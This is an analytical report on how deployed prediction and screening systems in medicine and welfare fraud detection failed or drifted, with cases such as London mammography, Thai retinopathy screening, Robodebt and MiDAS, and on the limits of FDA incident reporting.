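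The software update affected three kinds of model differently, although all were trained on old readings. A logistic regression's AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and a tree ensemble's rose from 0.872 to 0.934, presumably because the new software measures very stiff lumps better. The third model's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A hospital could not have predicted from the update's release notes whether its model would improve or get worse. Even the two models that improved may have needed new thresholds, since nearly all the readings they relied on had gone up.

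In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial algorithm on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices and found that its performance differed considerably between them. However, only 130 of the mammograms were from women with cancer, so the sensitivity estimate for each device is based on few cases.

### Breast screening in London

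The evidence for Google's mammography system was unusually strong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. In Britain two people read each mammogram. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers that were found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, and the first reader's was 95.2%.

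In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers ran the system in a silent trial at 12 London sites belonging to two of the same services. They had set its thresholds on older data, mostly from 2016, and aimed to keep its recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) within two percentage points of the first reader's. When they checked after about two weeks, the recall rate was far too high, so they raised the thresholds.

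| | Recall rate, AI | Recall rate, first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

Under the original thresholds, the system would have called back about 440 of 3,678 women, compared with about 175 for the human readers. In the workflow Google has in mind, the system replaces the second reader and a panel settles disagreements, so the panel would have done most of the extra work and some women would have had needless tests. The new threshold narrowly met the target at the first service, but at the second the gap was still more than five points.

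The ranking was unaffected. The AUROC, counting only cancers found at that screening, was 0.98 in both the older data and the live run.

Equipment was probably one cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also point out that human readers had come to recall a smaller share of women over the eight years, especially at the second service, and that the mix of women varied from week to week. The study was not designed to separate these causes. It also can't show how many additional cancers the system would miss at the higher thresholds, because the whole live run included only 73 women with cancer.

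A surge in real cancer is unlikely to explain the excess, because the human readers read the same images and their recall rate stayed around 4% to 5%. A hospital that had already replaced its second reader with the system would have had only half as many human readings to compare with the system's.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In screening programmes, a specialist examines photographs of the retina. Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so its health ministry worked with Google to try a system that analyses the photographs on the spot.

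Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics who used a system that checks eye photographs for disease. Its builders designed it to reject poor-quality photographs, since blur or darkness can hide signs of disease. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

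Rejecting a bad photograph fits the working definition of understanding, because the system recognised a case in which its usual reasons might not hold. The problem was the procedure that followed a rejection. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed this procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed rejected images along with the patient's records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without retraining the model.

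In a field trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. The two had practically equal specificity (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*).

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) first compared three commercial products on 500 eyes in northern India, using a cheap camera and no drops to widen the pupils. Human graders saw retinopathy in 133 eyes. One product flagged 446, and its specificity was 14%. A fourth product, which had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, dropped out because an interim analysis showed low specificity. The study does not give the products' earlier results on other cameras,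 so it cannot show how much of the low specificity was due to the change of setting.

The best product had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 68%. Its maker trained it further, and the researchers installed it at a rural health centre, where it analysed photographs of 686 eyes. Graders considered 50 photographs too poor to judge. The product accepted 46 of them, including all 21 from eyes with cataracts, which cloud the lens and hide the retina behind it.

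The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% at this centre, but those figures can't be right. The graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the product flagged only 124, so it cannot have caught more than 66% of the cases. The two figures were probably swapped. A sensitivity of 64.7% would mean that 122 of the flags were correct and two were false, which fits a specificity of 99.6%. If so, the product missed about a third of the affected eyes and raised almost no false alarms. A clinic that relied on the printed sensitivity would treat a negative result as near-proof that an eye had no retinopathy.

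A decision aid can still work well in poor surroundings. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 people in southern India, many in rural areas. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, it had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease, and it referred every severe case to a doctor. Its training data had included images from three Indian hospitals. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the sample kept only photographs on which three ophthalmologists agreed. The system also rejected 20.9% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, so its accuracy came with more referrals for unreadable images.

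An aid's builders choose how strictly it screens out poor photographs, and the right setting depends on how the burden of a needless trip compares with the harm of a missed diagnosis for the patient. Better photographs ease this trade-off. Bad light and power problems made 26% of the images in northern India unreadable. Duggal and colleagues then set up dark rooms and adapted the equipment, which raised the readable share to 95.6%.

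### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Nurses were complaining of too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts there and at three other health systems, comparing the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

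The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, and those who remained were sicker. If every patient who stayed away had been one without an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have made up 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in daily alerts, to 1,363.

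The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the new alerts were wrong. COVID-19 made many people dangerously ill, and some of them would have met a formal definition of sepsis. But hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial infections, which are treated with antibiotics, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Even a model that still predicted sepsis correctly could therefore have become a poor guide to treatment, because the same score now required a different action.

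### Slow decline in four deployed systems

A pandemic is hard to miss. Most changes in a hospital are smaller, and Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months to see what such changes do. Nobody retrained the models or moved their thresholds in that time. The main measure was the calibration slope, which comes from fitting the line

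$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{observed risk})=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted risk}),$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. In a well-calibrated model, the slope *b* is 1 and the intercept *a* is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
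| A, deterioration on the wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, 30-day risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's intercept also fell, to −0.36. If the slope and intercept describe the same line, about 48% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% deteriorated in the later period, as did about 8% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. A ward using a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to treat would have treated the wrong number of patients, even though the AUROC still looked respectable.

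In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened first. Within six months, their calibration slopes had fallen by more than the margin of error, while AUROC had changed by 0.01. System D was the exception, as its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope fell the least. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have been slow to notice D's decline.

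Kopanitsa next looked for measures that changed with the slope. Missing inputs had standardised coefficients of −0.42, −0.38, −0.24 and −0.21 in the four systems. A coefficient of −0.42 means that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs rose by one standard deviation. Late data had coefficients between −0.35 and −0.08. Patients' demographic characteristics had coefficients between −0.06 and −0.03, which were indistinguishable from zero. In models that pooled three of the four systems at a time, the measures of data flow explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, and the measures of patient mix 5% to 7%.

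In systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These gaps could plausibly explain the correlation, because many models replace a missing value with an older one or an average. For example, Do and colleagues' sepsis model used the last recorded value or, if there was none, the average from its training data. When a patient's alarming result is still pending, the model's input looks like any other patient's.

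It is still a correlation, from one organisation and about two years of monthly figures. A busier ward could cause both late paperwork and worse predictions. The comparison with patient mix is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the mix barely changed. The rate of the outcome that system A predicts stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and by the prevalence formula a shift of that size changes a 30% risk to 29%. The study shows that models can decay while the patients stay much the same, but not that a large change in patients would matter less than missing data.

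### What an expert would see through

The London readers saw the same images as the system without recalling 12% of the women as it did. A radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like can recognise one in a sharper or darker picture, so the excess recalls were partly due to the model's lack of understanding. But the readers had also had years to get used to the newer machines and to learn how many women their service normally recalls. A radiologist who had seen no images since 2016 might also have recalled too many women in the first week.

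Missing test results and cataracts are clearer cases. A doctor who sees that a blood result is pending will wait for it or call the laboratory, and an eye specialist knows that a clouded lens hides the retina. Builders could also have prevented the errors in both cases by having the aid withhold a score when an important input is missing or unreadable.

In the COVID-19 case, hospital staff knew why the wards were full of feverish patients, but the model had no input that could indicate a new virus and no past cases to learn from. Staff at Michigan used what they knew and turned the alerts off.

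Medical knowledge doesn't help with every change in patients or equipment. A doctor who moves from a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease to one where 2% do can't see the difference in any single patient, and will overestimate the risk until somebody supplies the local figure. Similarly, even the engineers who built a new scanner would have to measure how much it changes the scores. The builders and buyers are responsible for these failures, since they can collect a few hundred local scores before anyone acts on them.

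Such local data reveal only some errors quickly. The London team noticed the excess recalls within two weeks because it could count flags without waiting for diagnoses. If a new machine had instead made the system rank women less accurately while flagging the usual number, the recall rate would have looked normal, and many of the missed cancers would have been found only at the next screening, three years later.

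## Fraud and eligibility screening

Builders of fraud models have poorer records to learn from than builders of medical ones. A cancer that a screening aid misses is usually discovered eventually, but a false benefit claim may never be discovered unless somebody investigates it. Fraudsters will also try something else when their payments stop going through, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance in response to screening software.

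Fraud is also rare, which keeps the positive predictive value (PPV) low even for an accurate aid. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and estimates that fraud and error account for 2.0% of the spending. Most of the loss comes from claimants not reporting a change, such as a teenager leaving school. Whether a wrong claim is fraud or a mistake depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which records seldom show.

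### Learning only from the claims that someone checked

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, half from the north of a city and half from the south, and 2% of the claims in each half are wrong. Inspectors believe the south is worse, so they check 1,500 random claims there and only 500 in the north. They find 30 wrong claims in the south and 10 in the north. The office then trains a model on these records and counts every unchecked claim as correct. The recorded error rate is 0.6% in the south and 0.2% in the north, so the model rates southern claims as three times as likely to be wrong.

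Write *Y* = 1 for a wrong claim and *S* = 1 for a claim that somebody investigated. For claimants with characteristics *x*, the recorded rate is

$$P(Y=1,S=1\mid x)=P(S=1\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,S=1).$$

The first factor on the right describes the inspectors' habits and is unrelated to the claimants' honesty. If the office uses all 2,000 checks the following year on the claims with the highest scores, the checks all take place in the south and find about 40 wrong claims. The recorded rate in the north falls to zero, which makes the next model even more likely to give claims there low scores, although the two halves of the city are still identical.

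Training only on investigated claims would solve the problem in this example, because 2% of the checked claims were wrong in both halves. But this works only because the inspectors chose claims at random within each half. Real inspectors pick claims that look suspicious, sometimes for reasons that aren't recorded in the data, such as a neighbour's tip. The model then learns the risk among suspicious claims, and the office applies that estimate to everybody. Adding some random checks would correct this, but at a 2% error rate, 1,000 random checks would trouble 980 people with correct claims to find 20 wrong ones.

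### Retraining as thieves adapt

Card companies have better labels, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make, but card fraud changes faster. Suppose thieves test stolen card numbers with $1 purchases at online shops. Once a model learns to block these, the thieves switch to $20 purchases at petrol stations. Card companies therefore retrain their models on recent payments. They can test the new model on the latest payments with known outcomes, and adopt it if it catches more fraud than the old one with the same number of false alarms.

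Disputes may arrive weeks after a payment, so the most recent data, which contain the newest tricks, show less fraud than actually occurred. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, so the company doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. If the builders leave blocked payments out of the training data, the next model will be trained on few $1 tests and may stop blocking them, which would let the thieves go back to their old method.

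One remedy is to let a small random share of the flagged payments through. If the model flags 1,000 payments, the company lets 50 through, and cardholders dispute 40 of those, then about 800 of the 1,000 were probably fraudulent. In training, each of the 50 counts 20 times, so that together they represent all 1,000. The drawback is that the company lets through 40 frauds it could have stopped.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

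In 2013, the Dutch tax office began using a machine-learning model to choose which childcare-benefit applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked. The tax office trained it on correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare provider. The total was converted to a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications and could withhold payment and ask for documents. They could not see which indicators had produced a score.

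One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Scorecards and training records show that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office says it had used it since 2013. Nationality is partly relevant to eligibility, because foreign applicants must be living in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so being foreign raised the risk score even for people who were entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found this use of nationality unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and other misuses of nationality data.

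Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the tax office's model kept learning to flag foreigners more often. Such a loop was possible because the tax office regularly retrained the model on past cases. But a self-reinforcing loop should have made nationality more useful for prediction. When the tax office retrained the model in 2018, it found that nationality no longer added anything, so it dropped the indicator. To measure the loop, a researcher would need to know how many training examples came from random checks.

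The model was only one part of a larger scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 3,100 during the 31 months for which the nationality indicator is documented. The true number may be higher, because the tax office also described a different rule, under which staff checked nearly all applications scoring above 0.8. Staff also searched by nationality without the model. In two cases, they responded to fraud tips by requesting the records of every applicant with a particular nationality.

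A caseworker who knew the law would have asked whether a foreign applicant had a right to live in the Netherlands and, if so, disregarded nationality. The model lacked this understanding, but its builders had also not given it data on whether the applicant had that right. Nor did they give staff the reasons for each score, which made the error hard to notice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include nationality or gender, and its design let people see how each input affected the score. The city gave its code, documents and aggregate results to investigative journalists, who describe what happened in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

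The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. Every application that the model scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. If about 7% of applications were truly worth investigating, and applications otherwise resembled the training cases, a score of 0.56 would mean a risk of no more than about 9% after correcting for prevalence. That resemblance is doubtful, because staff had chosen the training cases for looking suspicious.

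The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally by some measures but not by others.

| Original model | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of acceptable applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
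| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners in the first three rows and against the Dutch in the last. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, then

$$\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{acceptable applications}}=\text{sensitivity}\times\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}.$$

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others. When *p* differs between groups, a useful model that makes errors cannot have the same sensitivity, PPV and false positive rate in both. The city chose to equalize the share of applicants wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation is hard on the applicant. But the values of *p* are based on labels assigned by staff. If staff had been too ready to label foreigners' applications suspicious, the table would understate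 how often foreigners were wrongly flagged.

The city then changed the weights of the training cases, and most of the difference between nationalities disappeared. In 2023 it used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, the reverse of the original bias, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found something hardly changed. In November the city shelved the project.

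Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have corrected the number of flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. The counterfactual test gives no clear answer here, since caseworkers using the ordinary process had found problems at about the same rate as the model. No official inquiry followed. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam gives no count of the people investigated and still claims that the model judges applications better than a member of staff.

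### Michigan's MiDAS

Some of the best-known failures in this field involved no machine learning. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided unemployment fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The state's unemployment agency wrote fixed rules, which it called logic trees, and a contractor turned them into software.

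When an employer's wage records disagreed with a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and the others had 14. If a claimant did not reply, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional. The software could not assess intent. After a fraud finding, it demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount, and if the person did not pay, the agency took money from their tax refunds and wages.

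Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in 2013. In 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she did not see. In 2015 she owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to her former address. She admits reporting the wrong wages but says it was a mistake.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 automatically decided cases found 93% were wrong. Decisions were still often reversed when staff had played some part. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that reviewers had reversed 47.5% of the cases with staff involvement that they had examined that year. The lower figure may reflect better judgement or simply different cases. The full review covered 62,784 cases and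 49,910 people, and the agency overturned nearly 70% of the cases, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

State auditors also criticised how the agency treated people after accusing them. One audit found that the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015, and a later audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, 2016). In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

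Any caseworker who thought about it would know that an unanswered message doesn't prove fraud. But putting caseworkers in charge would not have been enough, because staff who decided cases by hand had to apply the same logic trees. A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations and to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud. Some of that reluctance may have come from knowing how often claimants make honest mistakes. The failure of understanding lay with the agency's managers, because they wrote the rules.

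### Robodebt

MiDAS also had a formula that could create a discrepancy where none existed. It divided a person's three-month income evenly among the weeks, as the opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* describes. Australia used the same idea on a much larger scale in its Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019. The government averaged people's annual income from tax records over the year, compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits, and demanded money back when the two disagreed.

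Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns. She correctly reports no earnings and receives A$6,500 over the next 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the formula averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to nothing, so the formula gives her a debt of A$6,500. Both records are correct, and the debt comes entirely from the false assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

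Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, writes in The Conversation that this assumption is especially poor for people without standard full-time hours and for students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

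The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2023 a royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words quoted by the prime minister in his response (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to discover how such a "patently unreliable methodology" came into use, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

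A caseworker who knew that people lose jobs and change hours would have asked for payslips before calling the difference a debt. People within the system of government had this knowledge. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous appeals while the scheme continued. Officials had already been told that the method was wrong, so a more capable model would have made little difference.

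### Britain's Child Benefit suspensions

HMRC's 2025 campaign against people who claimed Child Benefit after moving abroad began with a reasonable idea and a careful trial. In 2024 it sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and sent back the details of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The comparison followed a fixed rule, and both departments knew its limits. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like one that was taken.

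Experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first and excluded anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to the rest while it asked for proof of residence. About 1.1% of the whole sample turned out to be ineligible, compared with 54% of the matches HMRC investigated, so the travel data greatly narrowed the search.

The experienced staff were not available for the full launch in August 2025. HMRC used temporary workers, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The search period also grew from 12 months to five years, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only later. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

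| Outcome by April 2026 | Trial | Full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Undecided | 0% | 3% |

In the full launch, 14,156 people (59%) were eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. The National Audit Office put the number of genuine claimants at over 8,000 when it announced its findings, which seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check. Neither figure is exact, because HMRC began accepting people's word over the telephone, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. It also stopped paying people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

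A PPV of 38% is good compared with the sepsis aids. But a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to look at the patient, whereas this flag led staff to stop a family's payments before anyone had made enquiries. People travelling to most European countries then received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. HMRC told the auditors that it had made no automated decisions, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But those staff no longer had to check the payroll record, which might have shown that the flag was wrong.

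Restoring the check at the start would have spared at least the 5,327 people it later cleared, or 38% of those wrongly suspended. Knowing how people travel would have helped others. Around 800 claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people may fly out from Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border home without creating a passenger record. In some cases, the child had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

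Other errors were harder to detect from records alone. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in 2023 and cancelled it because of illness, and that HMRC wrote to her about it two years later. Without a payroll record, even an expert could have resolved such a case only by asking the claimant. When HMRC resumed checks in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to answer before suspending payments. It also restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and at first opened only 50 new cases a week.

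The National Audit Office blames weak governance, since no senior official was responsible for the project and operational staff made the key changes without a formal risk assessment. It still credits the first launch with saving £60 million and wants HMRC to keep using such data.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. In January 2026 it started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to the agency's call for applications, technology companies run prior authorisation, deciding in advance whether Medicare will pay for selected procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or low value. The procedures range from skin substitutes to some knee operations, and the pilot could affect nearly 6.5 million patients in six states,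 according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

In Medicare's trial of prior authorization for select services, AI reviews the requests, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision to deny one. The companies running the reviews are paid partly according to how much they reduce spending, as reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *CMS trials prior authorization for select Medicare services*. Lower spending is a proxy for less waste, so this arrangement can reward companies for refusing necessary treatment as well as wasteful treatment.

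In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. In private Medicare plans, insurers approved over 92% of requests at least in part in 2024. The comparison is unfair to WISeR because it covers only procedures that the agency already suspected were overused. Abe Sutton, who directs the agency's innovation centre, replied that some difference from private plans was to be expected early in the pilot.

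Government records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF show technical failures, inappropriate denials and many replies that missed the 72-hour target in Medicare's WISeR pilot. One request was pending for 83 days. CMS says that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, that companies face financial penalties for inappropriate denials, and that patients and doctors can still appeal. *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, reports this position and describes an effort in Congress to end the pilot.

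The approval rates alone don't show whether a lack of understanding is to blame. A request may be refused at first because the software misjudged the patient's need, or because the doctor left out a document that any reviewer would have required. To find out which, independent clinicians would have to read the charts behind a random sample of first refusals and a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

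## What incident reports and recalls show

Researchers found most of the medical failures described so far by looking for them. An incident database contains only problems that someone noticed, linked to a device and reported. The main American database is a useful record of what goes wrong in ordinary use, but its reporting rules leave out many of the errors that audits find.

### How a report reaches the database

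The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes incident reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer and don't have to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients can report if they wish.

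Most reports come from companies that had to judge whether their own product was involved in the incident. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes research which found that nearly a third of manufacturers' reports missed the deadline and that three companies filed 54.8% of the late ones.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same accident, the FDA's device database, MAUDE, contains four records of it. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it, partly because nobody records how often people use each device. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system, which also covers drugs and vaccines, would replace MAUDE in May. MAUDE has no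 reports on benefit systems such as MiDAS because it covers only medical devices.

### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. It fails to flag a man's small bleed. The radiologist, perhaps reassured by the missing flag, overlooks it too, and the man goes home. Two weeks later he returns sicker, and another doctor finds the bleed. This error will reach MAUDE only if somebody rechecks the first scan, sees that the bleed was visible, learns that software had checked the image, and tells the manufacturer. Otherwise the miss looks like a hard case or a radiologist's mistake.

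Even then, the manufacturer may not consider the miss a malfunction. If it promised a sensitivity of 90% and 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, it expects the software to miss five of them. If a new scanner lowers the sensitivity to 80%, the software will miss ten, but none of the ten will look any different from an expected miss.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about calibration in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A report about one healthy patient with a predicted risk of 80% cannot show that the model's probabilities are too high. It is just as hard to record gradual changes in the patient population, or lower accuracy for one ethnic group, in a system designed for individual accidents.

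Staff also don't report every error they could. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) gives several reasons: people don't realise that a device contributed, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting isn't customary.

As a result, some products have an implausibly clean record. For *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health searched for incident reports and recalls in ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 authorised devices, and found none. Many of these devices look for cancer or decide which scans a radiologist should read first. Babic and colleagues' data do include two reports in the category for software that prioritises scans. But software that reads large numbers of scans must miss some disease, so the near-total absence of reports is better evidence of under-reporting than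 of safety.

A long list of reports may mean that a manufacturer is careful. HeartFlow, which makes software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. Hardian Health counted 137 reports for HeartFlow's product category.

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network may now pick up problems that hospitals are not required to report to the FDA, but only if someone notices them.

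### What the reports describe

Australian researchers searched MAUDE for reports on devices that use machine learning, from January 2015 to October 2021. They found 266 events involving 25 devices, and manufacturers had submitted 241 of the reports. Two researchers independently classified the main problem in each event and then settled their disagreements. (The published categories add up to 265.)

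| Main problem | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device captured no data | 203 | An X-ray machine's arm moved by itself |
| Device captured faulty data | 15 | Part of an image was missing |
| Algorithm gave a wrong result | 25 | A heart monitor measured the heart rate incorrectly |
| Other software fault | 4 | Changes to a radiotherapy plan did not save |
| User made an error in operating the device | 11 | A stray click moved the target of a radiotherapy plan |
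| User relied on the device for something outside its purpose, or ignored its instructions | 7 | A rhythm monitor reassured someone who was having a heart attack |

The researchers attribute 218 of the 266 events (82%) to problems with data input. In 203 of those 218 events, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical fault, so few of them resemble the missing laboratory results that can mislead a sepsis model. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%).

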